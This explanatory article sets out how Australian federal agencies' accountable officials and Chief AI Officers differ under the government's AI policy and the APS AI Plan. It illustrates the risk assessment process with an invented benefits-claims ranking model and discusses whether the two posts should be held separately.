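# Chief AI officers and accountable officials in Australian federal agencies

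## Where the two posts come from and which agencies must fill them

Australian federal agencies must fill two senior artificial intelligence (AI) posts, which come from different documents. The accountable official (AO) is accountable for implementing the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government (the AI policy), which the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) writes and oversees. The Chief AI Officer (CAIO) leads AI adoption within the agency. That post comes from the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service (the APS AI Plan), which the government released in November 2025. According to the Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack for agencies, the CAIO is in addition to the AO, although a small agency may appoint one person to both posts.

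The two posts are easy to confuse because the DTA's website carries both documents, and the 15 initiatives in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* (2025) include both an update of the AI policy and the appointment of CAIOs. The Department of Finance, which looks after the CAIOs, made a mistake in its article for public servants, *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS*. It described AOs as accountable for the APS AI Plan, but they are accountable for the AI policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* sets out the roles in the current version of that policy and does not mention CAIOs. Agencies must name at least one AO. For each use of AI that meets the policy's criteria for closer control, they must also name an accountable use case owner, who answers for that particular use.

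### The three central bodies

Three bodies at the centre of government share the work. The DTA advises on whole-of-government digital strategy, policy and standards. Agencies notify it when they name or replace an AO, and it manages the AI Review Committee, a cross-government group that gives non-binding advice on high-risk uses of AI. The Department of Finance runs GovAI, a shared platform with AI tools and training for public servants, and houses AI Delivery and Enablement (AIDE), the team that convenes and supports the CAIOs. The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC), which looks after the public service workforce, leads on AI training and on the standards for consulting staff when AI changes their work.

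The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a brief for the budget estimates hearings of May 2026, puts the funding at A$225.2 million over four years. Finance and the DTA get A$166.4 million of it to expand GovAI and to build and pilot its chat assistant. AIDE gets A$28.9 million, and the APSC and the DTA share A$22.1 million for training and workforce planning. The DTA's governance work, including the AI Review Committee, gets A$7.7 million, or about 3 per cent of the total. None of these items funds the two posts inside agencies.

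The same brief names a lead body for each of the 15 initiatives. Finance alone leads seven, including the CAIO initiative, which the DTA and the APSC support. The DTA alone leads four, including the AI policy, and the APSC leads two. Finance and the DTA jointly handle what the government expects of outside suppliers, while the DTA and the Department of Home Affairs wrote the guidance on public AI tools. The DTA's role in the CAIO initiative therefore comes from the plan, not from its own policy.

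### From the first policy to the 2026 deadline

The AO is the older post by more than a year. Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, and Ed Husic, then the industry minister, launched the AI policy in August 2024. Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that dozens of AI projects had been under way across the federal government the year before, with little regard to governance frameworks. Interim guidance on generative AI had existed for about a year, but the new policy was the first to require agencies to make a named person or body responsible for implementing it.

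Version 1.1, the first version, took effect on 1 September 2024. It gave agencies 90 days (until 30 November 2024) to name their AOs and six months (until 28 February 2025) to publish a transparency statement, a public account of how the agency uses AI. Information Age reported at the time that staff training was strongly recommended but not required.

Gallagher announced the APS AI Plan on 12 November 2025 in her annual statement on reform of the public service. Finance, the DTA and the APSC had developed it with the industry department and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The plan's three pillars are trust, people and tools. The AI policy update, and with it the AO's role, comes under trust. The CAIOs come under people, along with training and staff consultation. Poole (2025), a deputy chief executive of the DTA, wrote the following week that the plan had introduced "a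 new mandate" for agencies to appoint CAIOs.

The terms of that mandate took some months to settle. The plan's list of deliverables, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, sets only an expectation that "all agencies" will appoint CAIOs "in 2026", without specifying a type of agency. At the launch, Gallagher gave agencies until July 2026 and insisted on a rank of at least SES level 1, according to iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*. Level 1 is the lowest of three bands in the Senior Executive Service (SES), the top ranks of the Australian Public Service. Finance repeated the July date in its information pack of 25 November. The version now in use, on GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service*, sets a deadline of 30 June 2026 and applies the duty to one legal class of agency. The requirement agencies faced therefore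 came as much from the minister's direction and Finance's guidance as from the text of the plan.

Meanwhile, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) published version 2.0 of the AI policy on 2 December 2025, and it took effect on 15 December. The new version kept the AO and the transparency statement and made basic AI training mandatory for all staff. Agencies had until 15 June 2026 to adopt a strategic position, which states their approach to adopting AI. They have until 15 December 2026 to name accountable use case owners and set up an internal register of the uses those owners answer for. In January 2026 the DTA gave December 2026 as the start of all the remaining requirements. Finance's brief four months later has a phased timeline running to April 2027.

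Agencies were still measured against Version 2.0 in October 2026. That month, the *Australian Digital Health Agency* page of the APS AI Tracker, a website that follows changes in transparency statements, recorded that the agency had disclosed having a chief AI officer who worked alongside its accountable official.

### Whom the documents bind

Both documents are instructions from the government to its own agencies, not Acts of Parliament. Each depends on a distinction in the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which governs how federal bodies manage money and answer for it.

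A non-corporate Commonwealth entity is legally part of the Commonwealth. These entities include government departments, regulators, the Federal Court's administration and the departments that serve the two houses of Parliament. A corporate Commonwealth entity, such as the National Disability Insurance Agency or the National Library of Australia, is a legal person separate from the Commonwealth. Commonwealth companies are another group, which includes the broadband company NBN Co and the electricity company Snowy Hydro, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026).

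The rules for each kind of body are these:

| Kind of body | AO under the AI policy | CAIO under the APS AI Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-corporate Commonwealth entity | Must have one | Had to appoint one by 30 June 2026 |
| Corporate Commonwealth entity | No duty, but the DTA encourages it to apply the policy | No duty, but Finance strongly encourages an appointment |
| Commonwealth company | The policy's rules on coverage do not mention companies | No duty, but Finance strongly encourages an appointment |
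| Defence and national intelligence bodies | Outside the policy, free to adopt parts of it | No exception in the published rule |

The Department of Finance counted 104 non-corporate and 74 corporate entities in May 2026. By 1 July there were 106 non-corporate entities, because the National Environmental Protection Agency and the Australian Energy Regulator were created that week. A new non-corporate entity has a duty to fill both posts from its creation, unless one of the AI policy's exclusions covers it.

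### Defence and intelligence

Those exclusions are broad. The first version, on a page by the Digital Transformation Agency (2024), "does not apply to the use of AI in the defence portfolio". Nor does it apply to the national intelligence community, a group that the Office of National Intelligence Act 2018 defines. Seven bodies fall within that group as a whole:

- the Office of National Intelligence
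- the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security
- the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service
- the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, which works abroad
- the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation
- the Defence Intelligence Organisation
- the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission

The AI policy covers everything the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC do except their intelligence work, so each of them still needs an accountable official.

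Version 2.0 left this arrangement in place. Its chapter on coverage, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), lists the same intelligence bodies and lets Defence and those bodies adopt parts of the policy where national security allows. In explaining the update in January, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) described the exceptions for the defence portfolio and the intelligence community as consistent with the first version. Brookes pointed out in 2024 that the first version exempted many of the bodies most likely to put AI to high-risk uses, and the second version still does.

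The CAIO requirement has no matching exclusion. Finance publishes the names of agencies that have appointed a CAIO on the GovAI website, and the list includes the Department of Defence, ASIO, ASD, the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, the Office of National Intelligence, the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Digital Transformation Agency's *What we plan to achieve* says that military, defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies need not report publicly on their use of AI, but this does not exempt them from appointing a CAIO.

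ASIO has a CAIO to promote AI, but the DTA's AI policy does not require it to have the accountable official who answers for governance and risk in other agencies. Any checks on a CAIO in the intelligence agencies therefore come from outside that policy. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees these agencies and opened a preliminary inquiry into their use of AI in 2024. ASD also has its own ethical AI framework.

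The Department of Defence wrote its own rules, the *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). They cover the Australian Defence Force, the Australian Submarine Agency and the department itself, including its two intelligence organisations. Defence drew on the 2024 version of the AI policy for its principles and assigned the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, an internal hub, to develop ways to check compliance.

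Defence's "Accountable Officers" are different from AOs in the DTA's sense. An AO answers for how a whole agency carries out a policy, and Defence does not have to appoint one. An Accountable Officer answers for one AI capability at its present stage, and the role passes to someone else as the capability moves, for instance, from purchase into service. Before each handover, which must be recorded in writing, the outgoing officer must document the technology's risks and limits and explain them to the successor. The nearest civilian equivalent is the accountable use case owner.

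### The posts in Australia's wider AI policy

Both documents concern the government's own use of AI, and neither regulates companies. The APS AI Plan expressly excludes industry and personal use. When Husic helped launch the AI policy in 2024, he presented it as a first step alongside economy-wide measures, including mandatory guardrails the government was still developing. The APS AI Plan also ran alongside a separate national AI plan, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources led.

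Companies that sell to the government are affected to some extent. Finance now requires consultancies and other suppliers on two large purchasing panels to declare any planned use of AI in their services, and the DTA has published model contract clauses on AI use. The government sets these conditions as a customer, and a firm with no federal contracts has no dealings with an AO or a CAIO.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national Office of AI in July 2026. *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (AdNews, 2026) places it within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and *Australia to create Office of AI* (The Citizen, 2026) gives its purpose as coordinating the country's response to the opportunities and challenges of AI. The government announced standards alongside it, covering matters such as protection for creative workers and rules for data centres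 (Gupta, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*, 2026). Nothing in these accounts indicates that the office has authority over AOs or CAIOs. An AO is still accountable for a policy that the DTA oversees, and a CAIO still works with Finance.

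## What accountable officials must do

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, which supports version 2.0 of the AI policy, gives AOs five duties:

- be accountable for implementing the policy in the agency
- notify the DTA of new high-risk uses of AI
- act as the agency's contact point for AI coordination across government, and respond to the DTA's requests for information
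- take part in cross-government AI forums and processes, or send a delegate
- keep up to date as the policy's requirements change

The standard also has a longer list of actions an accountable official should consider, such as writing an implementation plan, measuring progress on each requirement, giving staff somewhere to ask about responsible use, and reporting to the agency's own governance bodies. Agencies can add further duties.

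### Who can be an accountable official

An agency's AO can be one person or the chair of a body such as a committee, and several officials can share the post. The DTA suggests chief information, technology or data officers, but an AO can also come from a business or policy area, because the policy is not only about technology. Unlike a CAIO, who must be in the SES, an AO has no minimum rank under the standard but must have enough authority and influence to get the policy carried out.

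The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI transparency statement* names two accountable officials, the manager of the agency's AI branch and its chief operating officer. But it divides their duties between the chief operating officer and a chief technology officer, so the agency seems not to have updated the list of duties after a change of personnel.

### Deciding whether a use of AI is in scope

The AI policy applies to uses of AI, not to whole systems. A use case is "a specific application of an AI system or systems" to achieve an objective or perform a task. A general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot may have many uses. An agency can assess each use separately or treat the whole product as a single use, with the controls that its riskiest application needs.

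Suppose a benefits agency receives more claims than its staff can check closely. A project team proposes a machine learning model that ranks claims by how likely they are to contain an error. Staff would review the highest-ranked claims by hand and pay the others after routine checks. In this example, all of version 2.0's requirements already apply.

While the team is designing the model, it must check the proposal against five criteria and document the result. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, a use is in scope if it meets any one of them:

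- The AI could do more than insignificant harm if people use it, misuse it or it fails. The harm may be to individuals or communities, to organisations, to the environment, or to rights that a cultural group (First Nations peoples, for example) holds collectively.
- The AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of them.
- Members of the public may interact directly with the AI, or it may significantly affect them, without human review.
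- The design of the AI involves personal or sensitive data, or security classified information.
- The DTA has directed agencies to treat the use as an elevated risk.

The ranking model meets the fourth criterion because claims contain personal data. It probably meets the first as well, since a bad ranking could delay money that someone needs for rent. The second is harder to judge because staff still decide every claim, but the model influences which claims get a close look and which people wait. The team should record every criterion that applies, so it would be sensible to include the second.

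Agencies should also think carefully about uses in seven areas, including recruitment, health, education and law enforcement. The list does not name welfare payments, but it includes profiling individuals, which is close to what the model does. A use in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk.

The policy exempts incidental uses, such as grammar checkers in ordinary office software. It also exempts early experiments that do not commit the agency to going ahead, put anyone at risk of harm, or create privacy or security risks. Under this exemption, the team could probably try the model on made-up claims, but not on real claimants' records.

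The project team does this first check. The agency is responsible for having it done, and no particular official has to sign the result. The AO is therefore accountable for whether the agency does these checks.

### The use case owner and the impact assessment

Because the model is in scope, the agency must name an accountable use case owner. The DTA recommends that agencies consider sharing this role between business and technology areas. In the example, the head of claims processing and the head of data analytics share it. They must register the model with the AO, and they are accountable for its impact assessment, its monitoring and any extra steps that a high-risk rating requires. They can delegate these tasks to other suitable staff.

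The assessment also involves an assessing officer, who completes it, and an approving officer, who reviews the work and the risk ratings. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) advises agencies to spread responsibilities among several officers where they can, so that no one person holds too many.

The assessing officer first rates the inherent risk. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment* defines this as the risk before the agency adds any new controls, with only its standard ones in place. There are eight kinds of risk to rate:

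- barriers to government services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping
- harm to people, organisations or the environment
- privacy
- security problems from the data
- security problems from the AI system itself
- damage to the government's reputation

For each possible problem, the officer judges how likely it is and how bad it would be, on a five-level scale from insignificant to severe. A matrix combines the two judgments into a rating. If people disagree or are unsure, they must choose the higher rating.

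In the example, the model learns from past reviews, which concentrated on people with irregular earnings. It might keep sending those people to the slow queue whether or not their claims contain errors. The officer rates the consequence as major, the second-highest level, and the matrix gives a high rating for discrimination. The other seven risks are rated low or medium. The overall inherent rating is still high because it is set by the highest single rating rather than an average, which would have hidden the discrimination risk.

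If all eight risk ratings are low, the assessing officer can recommend that the agency not do a full assessment, and the approving officer decides whether to agree. If any rating is medium or higher, the agency must complete a full assessment, change the proposal until every risk is low, or drop it.

The full assessment includes fairness, testing, privacy and people's ability to challenge a decision. The benefits agency would need to compare results for different groups and make sure claimants keep their usual rights of review. Under the guidance, the agency should also have someone who can answer questions in a court or tribunal about administrative action taken by an AI system. If the agency later wanted the model to refuse claims by itself, it would need legal advice, because the Digital Transformation Agency's *1. Basic information* warns that automating a decision under an Act generally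 requires express authority in legislation.

The team then removes earnings patterns from the model's data, sends a random sample of claims to manual review and limits how long any claim can wait. The officer rates the overall residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these new controls, as medium. The agency must finish the assessment and apply the agreed controls before it deploys the model.

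Staff have more room for judgement when rating residual risk than when rating inherent risk. The overall inherent risk rating must match the highest individual rating. The guidance does not repeat that rule for residual risk, where staff choose an overall rating after summarising the main risks and controls. The residual rating helps determine whether a case should go to the AI Review Committee, and an agency that wants its project to go ahead could be too optimistic about its own controls.

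An agency can use its own assessment process instead of the DTA's tool, but that process must include everything in the tool and produce the same or higher risk ratings. In either case, the assessing officer carries out the assessment, the approving officer approves it and the use case owner is accountable for it.

### The register and governance inside the agency

The agency must enter the model in its use case register, which the AO maintains. The register is an internal document. These are the minimum fields, with invented entries for the ranking model:

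| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Name and reference number | Claims review ranking, AI-014 |
| Description | Ranks benefit claims by likelihood of error so that staff can check the riskiest first |
| Type of AI | Machine learning |
| Lifecycle stage | Discover (the other stages are Operate and Retire) |
| Use of the DTA's technical standard for AI | Partially applied |
| Domain | Service delivery |
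| Usage pattern | Decision-making and administrative action |
| Use case owner | Names and email addresses of the two owners |
| Criteria that bring it in scope | Possible harm, influence on administrative decisions, personal data |
| Inherent risk | High |
| Residual risk | Medium |
| Last update of the impact assessment | 2 February 2027 |
| Last and next review (high-risk uses only) | None yet, then within 12 months of deployment |

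Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, if the inherent rating is high, the agency must report the model to its accountable official, even though the residual rating is lower. The report must give the reasons for the rating, the proposed controls and the risks that would remain. The agency must also have a designated board or a senior executive oversee the model. If the inherent rating is medium, the agency only has to consider doing so.

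In the example, the owners write the report and a board chaired by a deputy secretary oversees the model. The AO receives the report but has no veto under the standard. An AO who thinks the model is too dangerous has to persuade the board, unless the agency has given them extra powers or made them chair of the board.

### The AI Review Committee

Before deployment, an agency can also get non-binding advice from the AI Review Committee on new uses that have a high residual risk or that the agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the committee's membership and role on 22 June.

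The ranking model has a medium residual rating, so it would not reach the committee on its rating alone. The agency could still refer it as a highly sensitive case, and would have good reason to, because the model affects people who depend on benefits. The DTA's announcement describes the cases the committee advises on but does not state that agencies must refer them.

The committee has six members:

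- Chris Fechner, chief executive of the DTA, who chairs it
- Kate Conroy, general manager of the AI Safety Institute in the industry department
- Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner
- Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness, the National Cyber Security Coordinator
- Jo Talbot, an acting deputy commissioner of the APSC
- Andrew Watson, a deputy commissioner and the chief data officer of the Australian Taxation Office

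All six members of the federal AI oversight committee work in government. A spokesperson for Gallagher told iTnews that this was the plan from the start (*Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee*, 2025). The members know a lot about privacy, security and running large agencies, but the committee has no seat for an outside academic or a group representing people such as benefit claimants. Its chair also runs the agency that writes the AI policy.

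The committee had held its first meeting by 17 July 2026, when Poole (2026) spoke to the chairs of agencies' audit committees. Poole advised agencies to seek the committee's advice early enough to affect a system's design, and added that this advice "does not transfer accountability away from agencies". If the benefits agency followed the advice and the model still harmed claimants, the agency would be accountable for the harm.

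The committee can also review serious incidents, but only after the agency has finished its own response. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee*, these reviews are meant to find lessons and improve practice across government, so people who need an urgent remedy would have to seek it elsewhere.

### Telling the DTA

Once the agency has decided to deploy the ranking model, the AO must notify the DTA by email. The notice should cover four things:

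- the type of AI
- what the agency intends to use it for
- how the agency arrived at the high-risk rating
- any sensitivities

For the model, the AO might explain that a machine learning system will rank claims for manual review, that the rating comes from the risk of discrimination, and that some claimants are in financial hardship. The owners supply the facts, and the AO is responsible for sending the notice. The AO must also notify the DTA if the agency re-rates an existing use as high-risk, or if a use stops being high-risk.

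The stated purposes of the notice are to help the government develop ways to reduce risk and to show it the high-risk uses across all agencies. The DTA does not have to approve the model before it is deployed, and the standard sets no waiting period.

The DTA might learn of the model earlier from the register, which the agency must share with it every six months. A register can include uses that are still in development, so the model could appear there before the agency has decided to deploy it. But a project that moves from design to deployment within six months might not appear in time.

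After deployment, the owners must monitor the model and update its assessment if its scope, use or operation changes materially. They should also watch for changes that the agency did not make, such as a supplier's software update. Because the model is high-risk, the agency must review it at least every 12 months and report the results to the board.

### What changed between versions 1.1 and 2.0

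Most of this system is new. Version 1.1 of the policy required agencies only to make someone accountable for it and to publish a transparency statement, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* (2024) gave AOs nearly the same five duties they have now, but stated that the policy "does not make AOs responsible for the agency's AI use cases", although an agency could choose to give them that responsibility.

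| Subject | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for particular uses | Not the AO's, unless the agency adds it | Use case owners are accountable, and the disclaimer about AOs is gone |
| Risk assessment | Agencies decide which risks to assess | Agencies use the DTA's tool or an equivalent process |
| Notice of a new high-risk use | When the agency identifies it | When the agency decides to deploy it |
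| Use case register | Not required | Required, and shared with the DTA every six months |
| DTA requests for information | The AO should help the DTA reach the right people | The AO must also respond |

With the change to the notice, the DTA may hear from the AO later than before. The new standard is slightly inconsistent about the timing. Its opening list of duties still says that an AO notifies the DTA when the agency has "identified" a high-risk use, but its detailed instructions refer to a decision to deploy. The policy's chapter on impact assessment also refers to a decision to deploy, so the DTA probably intends that rule.

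Version 2.0 makes use case owners answerable for particular uses of AI, a responsibility that version 1.1 left unclear. Removing the disclaimer therefore did not make AOs responsible for every use in their agencies, but they must now also maintain a register. If the benefits agency never registered its ranking model, the AO would have to explain why. If the agency did everything the policy requires and the model still treated people unfairly, the model's owners would be questioned first.

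The Department of Finance's information pack for agencies overstated AOs' role by describing them as "Responsible for high-risk use cases". This contradicted the disclaimer in version 1.1 of the policy, which was in force when Finance issued the pack on 25 November 2025. Version 2.0 does not support the description either, because it makes AOs responsible for notifying the DTA about high-risk uses, while use case owners are responsible for the assessment and the extra controls. Finance's description would be right only in an agency that had given its AO this additional responsibility or made the AO the use case owner. The APS Academy's summary for public servants, *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, is closer to the standard, describing AOs as senior officials responsible for implementing the policy in their agencies.

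### If an agency does not comply

The standard and the AI policy's chapters on implementation, oversight and impact assessment set no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline, skips an assessment or fails to notify the DTA. An AO must respond to the DTA's requests for information, but the standard and these chapters do not give the DTA the power to suspend a use of AI.

The Privacy Act still governs the claimants' personal data, and anti-discrimination law applies to how the agency treats them. The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act requires officials to act with care and diligence, and the DTA's guidance gives failing to check AI outputs as an example of where that duty matters. A claimant could also challenge a decision under administrative law. Any legal consequences under these laws would follow from the harm or the unlawful decision, and a missing register entry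 alone would not be enough.

Audit and risk committees are responsible for much of the checking within agencies. Poole told their chairs that independent assurance "sits with" the committees and urged them to ask for evidence that controls work.

### Which duties are due

The requirements in version 2.0 start at different times:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Already in force when version 2.0 began | Name an AO and publish a transparency statement |
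| 15 June 2026 | Adopt a strategic position on AI and communicate it to staff |
| 15 December 2026 | Name use case owners, create the register and begin assessing new uses |
| 30 April 2027 | Check existing uses that the agency has not yet assessed and apply the policy to those in scope |

The other new requirements also start in December. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), they include the basic training for all staff, a process for handling AI incidents and a way for staff and the public to report safety concerns.

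On 6 December 2026, an agency must have an AO, a transparency statement and a strategic position. It does not yet need use case owners, a register or impact assessments, so it has no register to share with the DTA unless it created one early. The AO's duty to report high-risk uses already applies, but it may not have much effect yet because the inherent risk rating that triggers a report comes from an assessment that agencies do not have to begin until 15 December.

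The DTA encourages agencies to act sooner where they can, and some have. The corporate regulator had a register with designated owners by March 2026, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. Other agencies have needed more time. The statement recorded in February in the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* lists most of the requirements as in development, with due dates running to December.

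The hypothetical benefits agency could deploy its ranking model on 6 December without giving it an owner or doing an impact assessment, and still comply with the policy's timetable. The model would presumably count as an existing use, so the agency would have until 30 April 2027 to bring it under the new rules. By then, the model could have been ranking people's claims for almost five months.

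## What Chief AI Officers do and why the posts are meant to be separate

In the invented benefits agency, the AO makes sure the agency follows the AI policy when it introduces the claims-ranking model. The CAIO would start earlier, by looking for problems AI could help with, such as the claims backlog. The CAIO would also encourage the agency to try a model and question any approval step that seemed unnecessarily slow.

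On its page about the role, GovAI lists five core responsibilities:

- promote AI across the agency and find uses that would improve results for the public
- build staff skills so that people can use AI safely and effectively
- lead change, which includes challenging outdated assumptions and helping to overcome cultural and organisational barriers
- work across areas such as technology, data, human resources, policy, cyber security and privacy
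- work with other CAIOs and with AIDE

According to *People*, the Digital Transformation Agency's chapter on staff in the APS AI Plan, CAIOs also share guidance, oversee experiments and provide "contestable advice", which colleagues can weigh against other views.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is the main reason for the new post. In its information pack, the Department of Finance argued that this technology changes monthly, while government technology projects usually run on annual cycles. Generative AI also affects staffing, privacy, record-keeping and cyber security, and Finance wanted a leader who could consider them together.

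Finance expects all senior leaders, not only the CAIO, to learn about AI and encourage their teams to use it. The CAIO is the person colleagues go to when a project runs into "fear, uncertainty and doubt", and should weigh their concerns against the possible benefits.

Beyond this, CAIOs largely have to work out the job for themselves. Alex Roberts, who works in AIDE, admitted in *So you've been appointed to be your agency's CAIO* that there was "no nice and precise job description". Roberts suggested nine readings for new CAIOs to start with. One is a memo from the head of the software company Shopify that makes using AI a basic expectation of all staff. Two others warn against too much caution, and another warns against valuing efficiency over deliberation.

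### What CAIOs and AIDE do for each other

AIDE started work on 12 January 2026. It is responsible for delivering the APS AI Plan, and it relies on CAIOs to know what is happening inside agencies. Finance's information pack describes an exchange on three subjects:

| Subject | What CAIOs give AIDE | What AIDE gives CAIOs |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases | Valuable uses of AI that AIDE could speed up and spread | Help with adopting such uses and adapting them to the agency |
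| Obstacles | Reports of barriers to adoption, with details of how they arise | Solutions that apply across the public service |
| Data on use and benefits | Figures and first-hand accounts of how staff use AI and what they gain | Findings about AI's effects, to guide the agency's own plans |

If the benefits agency's lawyers cannot agree on whether staff may put claimants' letters into a summarising tool, the CAIO could take the question to AIDE. AIDE might find that ten other agencies are stuck on the same question and get one answer for all of them.

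This exchange has been slow to start. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s list of deliverables for the plan has CAIO meetings starting in early 2026 and AIDE resolving a first set of barriers late that year. But in its brief for the May hearings, the Department of Finance described AIDE as still in "discovery and mobilisation", with measures of AI use at the prototype stage. Information Age (2026) reported in July that the DTA had met AOs but had not begun its expected meetings with CAIOs. The plan makes AIDE responsible for convening CAIOs, so AIDE may have held its own meetings.

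AIDE also has limited power over agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency says in the plan's chapter on objectives that each agency remains responsible for its own adoption and use of AI. AIDE can recommend a tool that worked elsewhere, but neither that chapter nor the one on staff lets AIDE order an agency to use it.

### Who can be a CAIO

The CAIO must be a single SES official at level 1 or above, and agencies are expected to choose from their existing senior leaders. Finance asks for someone "very senior", although level 1 is the lowest rank in the SES. It also asks that the person be curious, driven, collaborative, strategic, capable and influential.

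CAIOs do not need technical expertise, but they must become comfortable discussing AI with the agency's technology and security chiefs. They can take the APSC's leadership courses, and the APSC is considering training designed for them. Information Age understands that they get no extra pay.

They may also have little extra time, because an existing executive already has another job. Finance's pack describes CAIOs as people "whose primary job is pushing opportunity", but neither it nor GovAI's page sets a minimum share of working time for the role or tells agencies to remove other duties.

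### What powers the post carries

According to the APS AI Plan, CAIOs will have "the mission and authority to effect change". The plan's chapter on staff does not explain what that authority consists of, and neither do the information pack or GovAI's page. None of them gives a CAIO any of the following:

- a budget
- the power to approve or stop an AI project
- the power to direct staff in other parts of the agency
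- a right to report directly to the head of the agency

A Chief AI Officer (CAIO) gets most of their power from the executive job they already hold. A deputy secretary can move people and money towards a promising project, while a more junior executive may have to rely on persuasion. An agency could give its CAIO more formal powers but does not have to.

AOs have no veto over AI projects either, but they have specific duties, such as notifying the DTA of high-risk uses. The documents set no comparable task for CAIOs. The plan's only measure of success for the initiative is that every agency appoints a CAIO, so an agency could meet it by appointing one who did very little.

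### Why the government wanted the post

In late May 2026, Gallagher told a Senate Estimates hearing, where senators question ministers and officials, that AI leadership across agencies had been "patchy" and that the appointments were meant to bring attention to AI where it was lacking. Gallagher compared the post to that of a chief information officer or chief operating officer and wanted CAIOs to be "driving it and responsible for it within their agency".

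At the same hearing, Finance's secretary, Matt Yannopoulos, told senators that the appointments were "not about distributing governance, or diluting it". He wanted "an advocacy and engagement point" in each agency through which Finance's team could promote safe and ethical uses of AI.

A chief information officer normally runs a division with its own staff and budget, while an advocate needs neither. The role in Finance's documents is closer to the one Yannopoulos described. His answer on governance is also right about the formal rules, because creating CAIOs took no duties away from AOs.

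### The case for two people

Finance argues that the posts should be separate because an agency may take reckless risks if everyone is pushing for more AI, or stagnate if everyone is managing risk. The CAIO is supposed to push for adoption within "the risk boundaries set by AOs", and Finance expects agencies to make better decisions by combining the two views.

In the benefits agency, the CAIO might want the ranking model running before a busy period. The AO might point out that the team has not finished the required impact assessment. The CAIO could accept that and still ask why the assessment has taken three months. Two people would have this argument openly, but one person holding both posts might settle it alone, and nobody else would hear the case for waiting.

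The AI policy itself separates the two roles less clearly. In its accountability standard, the Digital Transformation Agency asks AOs to build a culture that "fairly balances AI risk management and innovation", so they are meant to care about progress as well as risk. The standard does not mention CAIOs or require AOs to set risk limits.

The limits on a CAIO therefore come mainly from the policy, impact assessments and the agency's own rules. The Department of Finance, for example, will not approve uses that still carry a medium or high risk after safeguards, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* (2026). The department's AO and CAIO are different people who jointly chair its AI oversight committee.

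Finance wrote in its May brief that the CAIO initiative would achieve more where the two officials work together. That is plausible, but the brief does not compare agencies with one official to agencies with two. There was little to compare at that point because most agencies had not yet reported a CAIO.

### When the CAIO has another role

Finance lets agencies combine the post with other senior roles, and its pack lists what they might gain and lose:

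| The CAIO is also | Possible advantages | Possible drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information officer | Knows the agency's technology and can fit AI into it | May put technology ahead of people and policy, or internal systems ahead of benefits outside the agency |
| Chief data officer | Understands data quality, governance and privacy | May concentrate on data and neglect wider governance or changes to services |
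| AO | Brings strong governance and clear responsibility for results | May become too cautious, and may have little hands-on involvement in AI's strategic potential |
| Head of a business area | Ties AI to practical goals and results | May lose sight of the whole agency or of policy effects |
| Head of a policy area | Connects AI to services and public purposes | May neglect technical detail, and policy constraints may slow adoption |

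Roberts said the guidance was meant to make agencies choose deliberately instead of giving the post to the chief information officer by default. Any choice would involve some trade-off.

The drawbacks Finance lists for a combined CAIO and AO are mostly about too much caution. Too little caution seems just as real a danger, since an executive whose job is to promote AI might not scrutinise a favourite project closely enough. Elsewhere in the pack, Finance acknowledges the difficulty of being "both advocate and guardian".

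### IP Australia's case for one person

IP Australia, which administers patents, trade marks and other intellectual property rights, disagrees with separating the two posts. It made its deputy director general the AO in November 2024 and the CAIO in February 2026. In an audit report in June, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) quoted IP Australia's argument that appointing two officials would "set up a dichotomy" between driving adoption and being accountable for risk, which would be inconsistent with the agency's approach to risk.

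The argument has some merit, because deciding whether to use AI means weighing its benefits and risks together, and an official responsible for both cannot treat the risks as someone else's problem. The deputy director general is also not the only check, since a panel of specialists in security, data, law and risk reviews assessments of IP Australia's AI uses. But the panel only considers individual uses, and the agency has no second executive at the same level whose job is to question its overall direction on AI.

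The ANAO reported this reasoning without criticising it. Finance prefers separate officials, but recommends that an agency that combines the posts make "explicitly clear" what it expects of that person and how it will manage the tension. Finance does not ask agencies to publish this explanation or send it to anyone. The passage from IP Australia justifies combining the posts but does not explain how the agency would handle a clash between them.

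### Whether the design sets officials against each other

In December 2025, iTnews argued that the new post put CAIOs "in direct conflict" with AOs. The DTA had designed the AO role to restrain uncontrolled use of AI, and AOs might now have to restrain CAIOs too.

Finance would probably accept much of this description, since it tells CAIOs to "contest default processes and assumptions". Martin Stewart-Weeks, of the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, wrote more favourably on the GovAI website of a "creative tension" between innovation and compliance. Some disagreement between the officials is intended, so it is not in itself a flaw.

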